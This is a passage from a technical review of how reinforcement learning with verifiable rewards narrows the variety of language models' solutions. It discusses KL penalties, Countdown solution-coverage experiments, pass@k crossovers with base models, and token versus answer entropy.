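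*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) later derived the law as an approximation. The derivation requires a particular learning-rate schedule and a final model that always earns the full reward. The GRPO-trained models that Cui and colleagues tested averaged 39% and 46% across seven benchmarks, so the derivation doesn't really explain why the law fitted them so well.

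Like token entropy, the covariance does not distinguish connectives from content. Papamichalis and Ruane point out that a reward for formatting could therefore lower the measured entropy without changing the model's uncertainty about the mathematics.

### Further training on solved problems

In the example, the ratio of A to B keeps growing long after the model has become reliable. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that most of RLVR consists of this kind of update. Suppose one of eight answers to a training problem is correct. If the true success rate is 1/8, pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can still concentrate probability on the solutions the model samples most.

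The calculation assumes that the success rate seen in eight attempts is reliable, even when a success was lucky. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 4% chance of producing at least one correct answer in eight, and its pass@256 is only 72%. Pass@256 can still improve on such problems, though they will be a small minority unless the training set is very hard.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Problems that the model answered correctly in seven or eight of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64% of the training weight. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

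They then restricted the updates to problems with a given number of correct answers. Training only on problems with no correct answer raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, and training on problems with higher success rates tended to produce larger declines. This is good evidence that the choice of problems matters, but the result depends on their reward, which was −1 for a wrong answer and +1 for a correct one, without comparison to the group. With this reward, a group of eight wrong answers still changes the model by making those answers less likely. Standard GRPO would not update the model on such a group, or on a group of eight correct answers. Its pass@256 still fell below the base model's on all four benchmarks, so updates on perfectly solved problems can't be the whole cause.

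The theory also doesn't explain how training on one set of problems lowers pass@k on another. Shifting probability from B to A doesn't lower pass@k on a problem that both branches solve. The test score falls only if the loss of B carries over to problems where A fails, and a model of a single choice can't describe that. Plyusov and colleagues found that pass@k can fall even in mazes with only one correct path each, where there is no second solution to lose. Some of the damage must therefore come from training on one problem interfering with others.

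Chen and colleagues tested only 7B-scale models on one training set, and they expect diversity collapse to have other causes too. Their remedy, which mostly skips problems the model can already solve, lowers pass@1 somewhat.

### What a penalty for drifting does

A developer can discourage narrowing by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. The usual version subtracts β × KL(π ∥ π₀) from the reward, where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before RLVR and β sets the strength. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of what the ideal solution looks like. Setting the derivative of the penalised reward to zero for each answer y gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + constant, or

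π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Two answers with the same reward get the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β. In the example, β = 1 gives 64% for A, 32% for B and 4% for C. With β = 0.1, C falls to almost zero, and A and B have 67% and 33%. The ratio of A to B is 2 in both cases, while without the penalty it had reached 4 by the time C fell to 1%.

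The ideal solution also keeps some probability on a less reliable branch. When β is small, this solution is close to the starting model with the wrong answers filtered out. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues propose using that filtered model as an explicit training target. Suppose two branches are equally likely at first and succeed 90% and 30% of the time. After filtering, their probabilities are 75% and 25%.

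GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) read the same formula more pessimistically in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. If the starting model is 1,000 times as likely to use one correct method as another, perhaps because most of its worked training examples used that method, the ideal solution keeps the same ratio. Lowering β doesn't change it. When rewards differ slightly, a weak penalty magnifies the difference. With β = 0.001, an extra 0.01 of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to another by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. When rewards only mark answers as right or wrong, the relative likelihoods of correct answers come entirely from the starting model. "Collapse" here therefore means that the ideal solution falls short of an even spread over correct answers, not that it is narrower among them than the starting model.

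The theory above assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training reaches the optimum. In practice the KL penalty gives weaker protection, and often it is absent. The RLHF Book lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* notes that reasoning models often dropped the penalty to learn more. Regularisation is returning as models use more tools, but it limits drift from the distribution that sampled the training answers, so it does not keep the model close to its original preferences.

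Cui and colleagues did try a KL penalty against the starting model. It kept entropy stable but reduced accuracy.

The direction of the penalty may also matter. KL(π ∥ target) penalises a model only slightly for leaving out a branch. If the target is 67% A and 33% B, a model that always chooses A has a divergence of only 0.41 nats, whereas KL(target ∥ π) would be infinite. Kruszewski and colleagues blame this property for much of the lost diversity, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also argue for other divergences. A model that reached the optimum would still keep B, so their objection applies when training stops short of the optimum or the model can't represent it.

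Implementation details can also remove the protection. *Rate or Fate? (2026)* shows that a penalty applied only to the split between good and bad answers has no systematic effect on the ratios within either group. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, note that published methods differ in the direction, normalisation and estimator of the penalty. When the training answers come from an older version of the model, the gradient is exact only if the terms are weighted correctly. Two runs with a KL penalty may therefore protect alternatives to different degrees.

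### The case for concentrating on one branch

If one branch succeeds 90% of the time and another 70%, a model maximises RLVR's objective by always taking the better one. Splitting its attempts evenly would reduce its accuracy to 80%. When both branches always succeed, a user who needs one answer loses nothing if the model only uses one of them. Sinha and colleagues limit their concern to tasks that aim to find many good outcomes, such as designing molecules.

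Low entropy can accompany useful learning. *What Broke & Why* describes some low-entropy runs as productive sharpening. In another run, without any control on high-covariance tokens, entropy stayed high but accuracy rose and fell repeatedly. The paper recommends reading entropy together with validation results. The branch that training removes may also be just a synonym of the one it keeps.

When the branches are methods that work on different problems, favouring one reduces how many problems the model can solve over many attempts. For example, method A might solve 80 problems out of 100 and method B 50, including 15 that A can't, and the model might be unable to tell in advance which one a problem needs. Always using A solves 80% of the problems, however many attempts the model makes. Choosing A or B with equal probability solves 65% on a single attempt but approaches 95% after many.

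## Puzzles where every correct solution can be listed

To tell whether training has removed a correct branch, researchers need to know which correct branches exist, and in ordinary mathematics nobody has a complete list. If a model never writes a second method, training may have suppressed it, the model may never have known it, or it may not exist. Some puzzles, however, have so few solutions that a program can find them all. Researchers can then sample a model many times during training and see which solutions it stops producing.

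Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, did this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number once. Here are four ways to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, grouped by their first number and operator:

| First move | Solutions |
|---|---|
| 4 × | 4 × 7 − 9 + 5; 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 |
| 7 × | 7 × (9 − 5) − 4 |
| 5 × | 5 × (7 − 4) + 9 |

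Zhou and Li call each group an entrance family. They count solutions that differ only in the order of a sum or product as one. Solution coverage is the share of all distinct solutions that the model finds in 320 attempts. If these four were the full set and a model found only the two that begin with 4 ×, its pass@320 would be perfect, but it would have covered 50% of the solutions and reached one of the three families.

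### Starting a solution and completing it

A model can miss a family because it never makes the first move, or because it makes the first move and then gets the rest wrong:

chance of solving through a family = chance of starting it × chance of completing it once started

Suppose one model starts with "7 ×" in 1% of its attempts and correctly completes half of those. Another starts with "7 ×" in half of its attempts and correctly completes 1% of those. Both solve the puzzle this way in 0.5% of attempts, but the first model only needs to start with "7 ×" more often, while the second needs to get better at the arithmetic.

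Zhou and Li measured the first factor mainly by letting the model answer freely. For the second, they wrote an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *" into the answer and let the model continue. They studied two training runs. In one, they trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method related to GRPO that compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of with the rewards for a group of answers. For the other, they used a public series of saved versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with GRPO. They tested the PPO run on 150 new problems and the GRPO run on 135.

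### Coverage rose before it fell

| Version of the model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO: base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO: step 25 | 0.5% | 41.6% | 18.9% |
| PPO: step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO: step 75 | 12.9% | 54.3% | 28.3% |
| PPO: step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO: step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO: step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
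| GRPO: step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

In the PPO run, coverage more than tripled in the first 50 steps and then fell by two-thirds. Part of the early rise came from the model learning the answer format. Fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs were in the required format, so the base model could find a solution and get no credit. Zhou and Li therefore measure the loss from step 50, the first checkpoint they consider reliable.

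That is a reasonable choice, but step 50 also had the highest coverage of the run, and the final model's coverage was about the same as the base model's. The run therefore shows that further training removed variety that earlier training had brought out, not that the final model can produce fewer solutions than the base model.

Pass@1 rose 5.6-fold between steps 50 and 275. (The paper's text gives this rise as "more than fiftyfold", which matches its table only if the interval starts at step 25.) Pass@1 had peaked by step 150, and coverage kept falling after that.

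The PPO model's coverage fell both because it stopped solving some problems and because it found fewer solutions to those it still solved. On the 58 problems it solved at both steps, coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6%. This is the clearest evidence of narrowing, because it excludes the problems the model stopped solving.

Another 33 problems went from solved at step 50 to unsolved at step 275, and 2,048 attempts on each recovered none of them. Zhou and Li treat these as lost, but the model may simply have run out of space while still searching. It had trained with room for 1,024 tokens, while the test stopped it at 256, and at step 275 none of its 320 outputs for any of these problems contained a readable answer. Zhou and Li checked the effect of answer length by re-scoring existing outputs, which can't rule this out. When they restarted the model from a point just after one of its own failed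 attempts, with no hint, it solved these problems 11.7% of the time. The GRPO test allowed 1,024 tokens and coverage still fell by 43%, so the 256-token limit can't explain the narrowing in both runs.

### How much of the change came before the first calculation

To find where in a solution the probability had fallen, Zhou and Li calculated how likely an early and a late version of the model were to write each token in correct solutions from their solver. They split each solution at its first arithmetic operator.

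| Run | Fall in log-probability per token before the first operator | Fall per token afterwards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 25 to 275 | 4.50 nats | 0.28 nats | 16 |
| GRPO, step 25 to 450 | 8.08 nats | 0.71 nats | 11 |

A fall of 4.50 nats divides a token's probability by about 90, while a fall of 0.28 nats divides it by about 1.3. The total falls differ by a smaller factor because the opening is much shorter than the rest of the solution. The PPO model's log-probability fell by 8.5 nats before the first operator and 3.1 nats afterwards, a ratio of less than three.

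Some of the 11-fold difference probably also reflects how the model phrases an opening rather than which first move it makes. By step 450, the GRPO model gave tokens in the solver's openings an average probability of about one in three million, yet it still reached 57% of the entrance families in 320 free attempts per problem. It must have reached them in different words. The drop in families reached, from 93% to 57%, is more direct evidence that the model started fewer of them.

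### Supplying the first move

Zhou and Li then chose up to two families per problem and measured how often the trained model completed a solution in each, with and without the first number and operator.

| Result at the end of training | PPO run | GRPO run |
|---|---|---|
| Solved through the chosen family, no first move supplied | 1.8% | 10.4% |
| Solved through the chosen family, first move supplied | 21.2% | 18.8% |
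| Solved by any route, no first move supplied | 6.0% | 43.4% |
| Solved by any route, first move supplied | 26.1% | 35.4% |

The paper's best-known result is the rise from 0.018 to 0.212 in the PPO run. Zhou and Li conclude that the trained model can still complete alternative solutions but no longer starts them.

Some increase is inevitable, because supplying the first move removes one of the two obstacles. The PPO baseline also looks artificially low, seemingly because the altered prompt reduced the model's performance. Without a first move, it succeeded by any route in only 6.0% of attempts in this test, compared with 28.5% in the ordinary one. The GRPO model performed normally without a first move, and its increase was less than twofold. Its overall success rate fell, which suggests that its usual openings worked somewhat better for it.

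The evidence that training preserved the ability to complete solutions is stronger. With the first move supplied, the PPO model's success rate in the chosen family rose from 11.3% at step 50 to 21.2% at step 275, and the GRPO model's rose from 13.1% to 18.8%. Zhou and Li attribute 65.5% of the PPO model's overall gain in accuracy to better completion and the rest to a shift towards more successful first moves.

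Once the first number and operator were fixed, the puzzles were often easy to finish, and choosing the remaining steps at random would succeed about 7% of the time. On four-number puzzles, the PPO model completed only 4.9% of attempts after being given the first move, compared with 1.3% for random choice. Most of its successes must have come from three-number puzzles, which leave little to work out after the first move.

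How often the model could complete a neglected family depended on whether it had ever used that family. Zhou and Li found 28 families that the PPO model started in at least 5% of attempts at step 50 and in none of 320 attempts at step 275. When given the first move, the final model completed 52.9% of attempts in these families, close to the 47.5% at step 50. In a broader set of 276 families that the final model never started, it completed only 8.7% of attempts.

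In a related test, supplying just the first number left the success rate at 1.5%, while supplying a complete first calculation raised it to 21.1%. The choice that matters here seems to span several tokens, so a search for a single forking token could miss it.

### Attempts to recover the missing solutions

If the model can still finish certain solutions but no longer starts them, changing how it begins should bring them back. Zhou and Li tried seven changes to the final PPO model on 100 problems, with 64 attempts at each problem.

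| Change | Pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Ask for a different valid method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Force a different first operator | 28.6% | 10.4% |
| Mix in the step-50 model's predictions for the final answer only | 26.9% | 10.5% |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Mix in the step-50 model's predictions during the reasoning | 27.7% | 12.4% |
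| Average layers 20–28 with their step-50 values | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Take half the attempts from the step-50 model | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Averaging the layers raised coverage by 37% with no loss of accuracy. Taking half the attempts from the step-50 model nearly doubled coverage, but accuracy fell sharply because that model is usually wrong.

The results in the table are less clear-cut than Zhou and Li's conclusion that surface changes fail and changes aimed at the opening succeed. They count mixing predictions during the reasoning as a success, but it added 1.3 percentage points, about the same as asking for a different method (1.4) or raising the temperature (1.6). The two changes with larger gains affect every token the model writes, so they don't show that the opening is responsible. Forcing a different first operator does target the opening, but it didn't help. Zhou and Li argue that this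 is because an operator alone doesn't identify a workable first move.

Zhou and Li also tested the idea more directly by using a solver to list every first move that could lead to a solution, then dividing the attempts among those moves without increasing the total number of tokens. On 128 problems, this raised the final model's coverage by 7.7 points over ordinary sampling. It made no difference at step 50, when the model still varied its first moves. These results fit their account well, but the method needs a solver to identify the workable first moves in advance.

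### Larger models and ordinary mathematics

Zhou and Li also used six mathematics benchmarks to compare 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models with versions trained using the SimpleRL recipe. No solver can list every solution to these problems, so they looked at the first complete calculation in each answer.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Entropy of the first calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
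| 7B base | 37.9% | 75.4% | 1.06 nats |
| 7B after RLVR | 51.0% | 76.0% | 0.74 nats |
| 14B base | 37.7% | 77.4% | 1.21 nats |
| 14B after RLVR | 54.6% | 77.4% | 0.71 nats |

After training, first calculations were less varied at both model sizes, and the same was true among correct answers to grade-school problems. In one problem, Henry bakes 15 more cookies than he intended, drops five and has 110 left, and the question is how many he baked last year. The 7B base model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct answers. The trained model never did so in 64 attempts, and it set up the same algebraic equation in 53 of them.

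These checks make it less likely that narrowing is limited to 3-billion-parameter models. They are weaker evidence about methods, because two answers can begin with different calculations and still use the same approach. Pass@64 did not fall, so the loss of variety had little effect on which problems the models could solve. Zhou and Li also gave the trained 7B model first calculations that the base model used but the trained model had not written in 64 attempts. The trained model then reached the right answer 85% of the time on grade-school problems and 71% on harder ones. They also found that the change in probabilities was spread over a broad early part of the answer, with no jump at a single token.

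RLVR did not always have this effect. In the Olmo 3 7B series, it raised pass@1 from 50.8% to 61.3%, while the entropy of the first calculation fell only from 1.27 to 1.14 nats. Zhou and Li attribute this to the training stages before RLVR. The training data may matter as much, since *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that two lines of Olmo 3 models differed in diversity after the same sequence of training methods on different data.

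Zhou and Li also fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model on solver-written Countdown solutions. Coverage was 47.1% with one solution per problem and 76.6% with eight, compared with 26.8% for the GRPO model. The fine-tuned models were less accurate than the GRPO model, with pass@1 of 12% and 29%. When Zhou and Li continued training a four-solution version with GRPO, the entropy of its answers fell to an average of 0.085 nats, even though it had first been trained on varied solutions.

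### Supervised training on hidden choices

Supervised fine-tuning can also cause narrowing. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) had already linked it to overconfidence that makes repeated sampling less useful. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the narrowing comes from the training examples. A worked solution usually takes one path without explaining why. At what they call a fork in the road, where nothing earlier in the text indicates which path to take, the model learns to choose based on irrelevant cues.

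Their first test uses a star graph, in which several chains lead out from one starting point. Here is a small version, written as equations:

n = 10, m = n + 12, k = m + 3, l = n + 19, x = l + 2. What is x?

A forward solution starts from n and must go to either m or l, but only l leads to x. A reverse solution starts from x and follows the dependencies back to l and then n, with only one option at each step. Nguyen and colleagues used two chains of length ten and trained models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters on 6,400 examples.

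Models trained on reverse solutions soon scored almost perfectly at every k and stayed there. For models trained on forward solutions, pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k for larger k rose and then fell. These models had become highly confident in their choice of chain, including when it was wrong.

Unwarranted confidence can greatly lower pass@k without changing pass@1. Suppose a model chooses between two chains, one of which is correct, and makes no other mistakes. If it picks each chain half the time, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is 99.6%. If it gives 99% probability to one chain, and that chain is right for half of the problems, pass@1 is still 50% but pass@8 is only 54%.

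The first choice is difficult to learn even in isolation. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), which introduced this kind of task, GPT-2 Large was trained to predict only the first step. It was right 50.2% of the time with two chains and 10.4% with ten, about the same as guessing.

Nguyen and colleagues then kept the forward order but added a sentence before each solution that listed the variables the target depends on and named the correct chain. Pass@32 now stayed at or near 100% throughout training, which rules out the direction of the solution as the cause. But the added sentence effectively writes out the backward search, so it gives the model both a reason for the choice and a way to work it out. Under GRPO, pass@k likewise fell for models that had first learned forward solutions but not for those that had first learned reverse ones.

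Each star graph has only one correct chain, so it shows a model losing correct answers, not losing variety among them. A second experiment, by Nguyen and colleagues, addresses the loss of solution methods more directly. They fine-tuned models on grade-school problems with equal numbers of solutions in prose and in Python code. In one dataset each problem had only one kind of solution, and in the other each problem had both.

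Models trained on one kind of solution per problem, either prose or code, increasingly settled on one of the two for each new problem, and their pass@k at large k rose and then fell sharply. Models trained on both kinds for each problem continued to use a mixture, and their pass@k fell only slightly. A dataset can therefore be varied overall and still train a model to settle on one method for each problem. The result also held for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model.

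Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model can still use the other methods, but that its choice of first token keeps it from doing so. Starting each answer with a token chosen at random from the eight most likely recovered much of the lost pass@k. But by the end of training, raising the temperature to 1.3 worked about as well. For one model, pass@64 was 91% with varied first tokens and 90% with the higher temperature. For the other, it was 79% and 80%. The experiment shows that the missing answers can be recovered, but it gives little reason to think that the first token is special.

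### Beyond small models and short puzzles

Narrowing after RLVR also occurs outside Countdown. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on five tasks, including graph colouring and meal planning, with three reinforcement learning algorithms. For each task, a program can check whether two correct answers are different solutions. The chance that two correct answers differed fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. But the models wrote only short final answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about long reasoning traces.

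Much larger models also favour a few solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol eight times on each of 128 graph-colouring problems. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the model found an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. In tests with 512 attempts per problem, it still missed many of the known solutions. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026), 521 people gave more varied solutions than GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.5 Flash in all five types of puzzle. On a scale from 0 (always the same solution) to 1 (an even spread), people averaged 0.68 on make-24 puzzles, while the models averaged 0.45 to 0.63. On Sudoku, people averaged 0.91 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.02.

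Both comparisons tested only finished models, so neither shows what made these models so uniform. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) compared stages of training in Olmo 3 7B Think. They found that the model already concentrated on one solution after supervised fine-tuning and that RLVR made no clear difference. They could not test the base model.

Hou and Tang also found that models of up to 120 billion parameters can still produce solutions they rarely give. They used logic puzzles with up to six solutions and added clues that left only one valid. On one type of puzzle with six solutions, three models gave the rarest solution in 4% to 10% of attempts without the added clues, but in at least 95% when the clues required it. This agrees with Zhou and Li's finding that a model can often complete a solution it no longer starts, although the added clues also make the puzzle easier.

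On harder tasks, reinforcement learning can increase the number of problems a model solves even when it gets many attempts. In *AuXSpec* (2026), it raised pass@256 from 85.7% to 96.3% for a 27-billion-parameter model that writes program specifications. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), it raised pass@256 in competitive programming from below 60% to about 73%. Both results count problems solved, not different solutions to the same problem, so they don't rule out the kind of narrowing seen in Countdown.

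## Benchmark comparisons with many samples per problem

Most mathematics and programming benchmarks have no complete list of solutions, so researchers who study larger models usually count how many problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They reasoned that a single attempt measures how reliably a model solves a problem, while hundreds of attempts show whether it can solve it at all. If RLVR teaches new reasoning, the trained model should stay ahead of its base model even when both get hundreds of attempts.

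The comparison covered Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and two models trained by other teams, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, on six mathematics benchmarks. It also included two coding models and one that reasons about images. The trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them at between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32B base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

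The loss of coverage grew with training. On held-out olympiad-level problems, the first 150 steps of GRPO raised a 7B model's pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1% and barely changed its pass@256 (69.1% to 68.3%). The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Three of the five other algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on these problems, so the loss is common but not universal.

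Lower entropy did not fully explain the loss. When the researchers raised a trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A KL penalty, which in theory should preserve alternatives, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already find, and that the base model sets the limit of its reasoning. They also say that all the RLVR-trained models' reasoning paths already exist in the base models. Their direct evidence is that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's responses, but they checked this on only two AIME problems. Unlike the RLVR-trained models, a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its base model at every k.

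The phrase "already in the base model" has a clear meaning only for a stated number of attempts. The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so a base model can in principle write any solution of finite length.

### Questions gained and lost

A model's average score can stay the same while the questions it solves change. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore compared models question by question. They drew up to 8,192 answers per mathematics question and at least 1,024 for most other questions. In the table, a model "gained" a question if it produced no correct answers before RLVR and at least one after, and "lost" a question if it produced at least one before and none after.

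| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |
| OVR 7B (images and text) | 781 | 3 | 4 |

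Losses outnumber gains for every model. All eight were already fine-tuned before RLVR, so the table leaves out any narrowing that fine-tuning had caused. It also counts questions rather than solutions, so a question appears in the first column even if a model went from five methods of solving it to one.

Some of the turnover is luck. If a model solves a question once per 8,192 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of failing all 8,192 attempts in a batch. Comparing two such batches from the same unchanged model would make the question look lost 23% of the time and gained 23% of the time. Luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so the gap between 48 and 175 is far too large to be luck, but the differences in the last three rows could be. A "lost" question may also still be solvable. After 8,192 failures, the true success rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,700 (the 95% upper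 limit).

Wu and colleagues also tested ProRL, whose name stands for prolonged reinforcement learning, on puzzles that a program can generate and check. Three of them show how differently the comparison can turn out:

| Puzzle | Pass@1 before RLVR | Pass@1 after | Largest k | Pass@k before RLVR | Pass@k after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
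| Boxnet | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |

In graph colouring, training made existing successes far more reliable. In leg counting, it also left the model unable to answer some questions it could answer before. Boxnet is the hardest result to reconcile with Yue and colleagues' conclusion, because the trained model's lead doubled as the number of attempts grew. Wu and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to combine skills it already partly had, or to write answers in the required format. They corrected common formatting errors before scoring, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

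### When token entropy rises and answers become more alike

Wu and colleagues also measured how varied the final answers were. They drew 32 responses to each question in five mathematics benchmarks and calculated the entropy of the extracted answers. Each table cell gives the values before and after RLVR, with entropy in nats.

| Trained model | Accuracy | Average token entropy | Answer entropy |
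|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| AceReason 7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork 7B | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| AceReason 14B | 75.4% → 79.6% | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |
| DAPO 32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

Answer entropy fell in every model, but token entropy rose in two of them. Both can happen at once because many different traces can end in the same answer:

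entropy of the whole trace = entropy of the final answer + average entropy of the trace given its answer

The entropy of a whole trace is the sum of its token entropies, averaged over traces. If a model finds more ways to write out the reasoning for one answer, the entropy among traces with that answer grows, and token entropy can rise even as the answers converge.

DAPO-32B's average response grew from 1,426 tokens to 4,989 during training. Multiplying length by average entropy per token gives roughly 260 nats per response before training and 1,450 after. ProRL's responses became shorter, and the same rough calculation gives a fall from about 4,600 nats to 3,400. Although ProRL's average entropy per token rose, its responses as a whole probably became less varied.

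This undermines any argument that uses token entropy as a measure of diversity. A training method that keeps token entropy high, such as DAPO's clip-higher setting, doesn't necessarily keep the model's conclusions varied. Low token entropy doesn't prove that the conclusions lack variety, either. Skywork 7B ended with lower token entropy than AceReason 7B but gave slightly more varied answers.

Answer entropy can fall without a loss of useful ideas, because most of these questions have one right answer and the measure includes wrong and unfinished answers. Suppose a model is right half the time and otherwise spreads its attempts evenly over five wrong answers, which gives an answer entropy of 1.50 nats. If training makes it right 80% of the time and its errors stay evenly spread over the same five answers, the entropy falls to 0.82 nats.

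### Lucky guesses

Pass@k also counts lucky guesses, which are a high risk on AIME because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such guesses explain why base models catch up. Their alternative metric, CoT-Pass@K, uses the usual pass@k formula but counts a correct answer only if the reasoning is also correct. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each trace several times, and the researchers manually checked some of its judgments on the hardest problems.

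In a comparison of DAPO-32B with its base model, the base model caught up with or passed the trained model on ordinary pass@k. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The trained model's advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, and absent on Minerva.

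Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning on average, provided that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. For example, suppose half of a model's traces reason correctly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half reason incorrectly and reach it 30% of the time. In a large group, the traces with correct reasoning would score +0.61 on average and those with faulty reasoning −0.61. But the proof does not distinguish between valid methods, so it could still hold for a model that abandoned all but one of them.

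Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing, so they read the successful traces for the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing easily guessed problems, the base model had a valid trace for five of six problems (leaving out one unclear case) and the trained model for four of six. They also found the crossover in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test.

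The hand checks cover few problems and mostly smaller models, so they don't refute Wen and colleagues' AIME result. However, that result depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of faulty traces, a problem with 100 lucky answers has a 63% chance of counting as properly solved. This would mostly help the base model and hide part of the real gap. If the judge instead rejects valid but untidy reasoning, it could create a gap that doesn't exist.

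Programming is a better test of whether guessing fully explains the crossover. Wen and colleagues cite a report by AceReason's developers of a lasting gain from RLVR on a recent set of LiveCodeBench problems. When Wu and colleagues tested the 7B version on that benchmark with 2,048 attempts per problem, RLVR's advantage had disappeared, but the model's score was only one problem lower after RLVR (63.4%) than before it (64.1%). Lucky guesses probably account for much of the crossover on AIME but little of it in code.

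### Longer and more varied training

ProRL's developers suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and used too few kinds of task. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, with a KL penalty whose reference model they periodically replaced, and reported that this expanded the range of problems the model could solve. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the general case that, with unfamiliar tasks and enough training time, a model can find new solutions and learn to repeat them, especially on problems just beyond its current ability.

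Wu and colleagues' results support part of this claim. Of the 48 questions that ProRL's second version gained, 39 were outside mathematics. But it also lost 113 questions outside mathematics, so longer training did not prevent a net loss there. Four of ProRL's developers also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, so the two sides of this disagreement overlap. According to Wen and colleagues, the original ProRL paper acknowledged some losses in pass@k.

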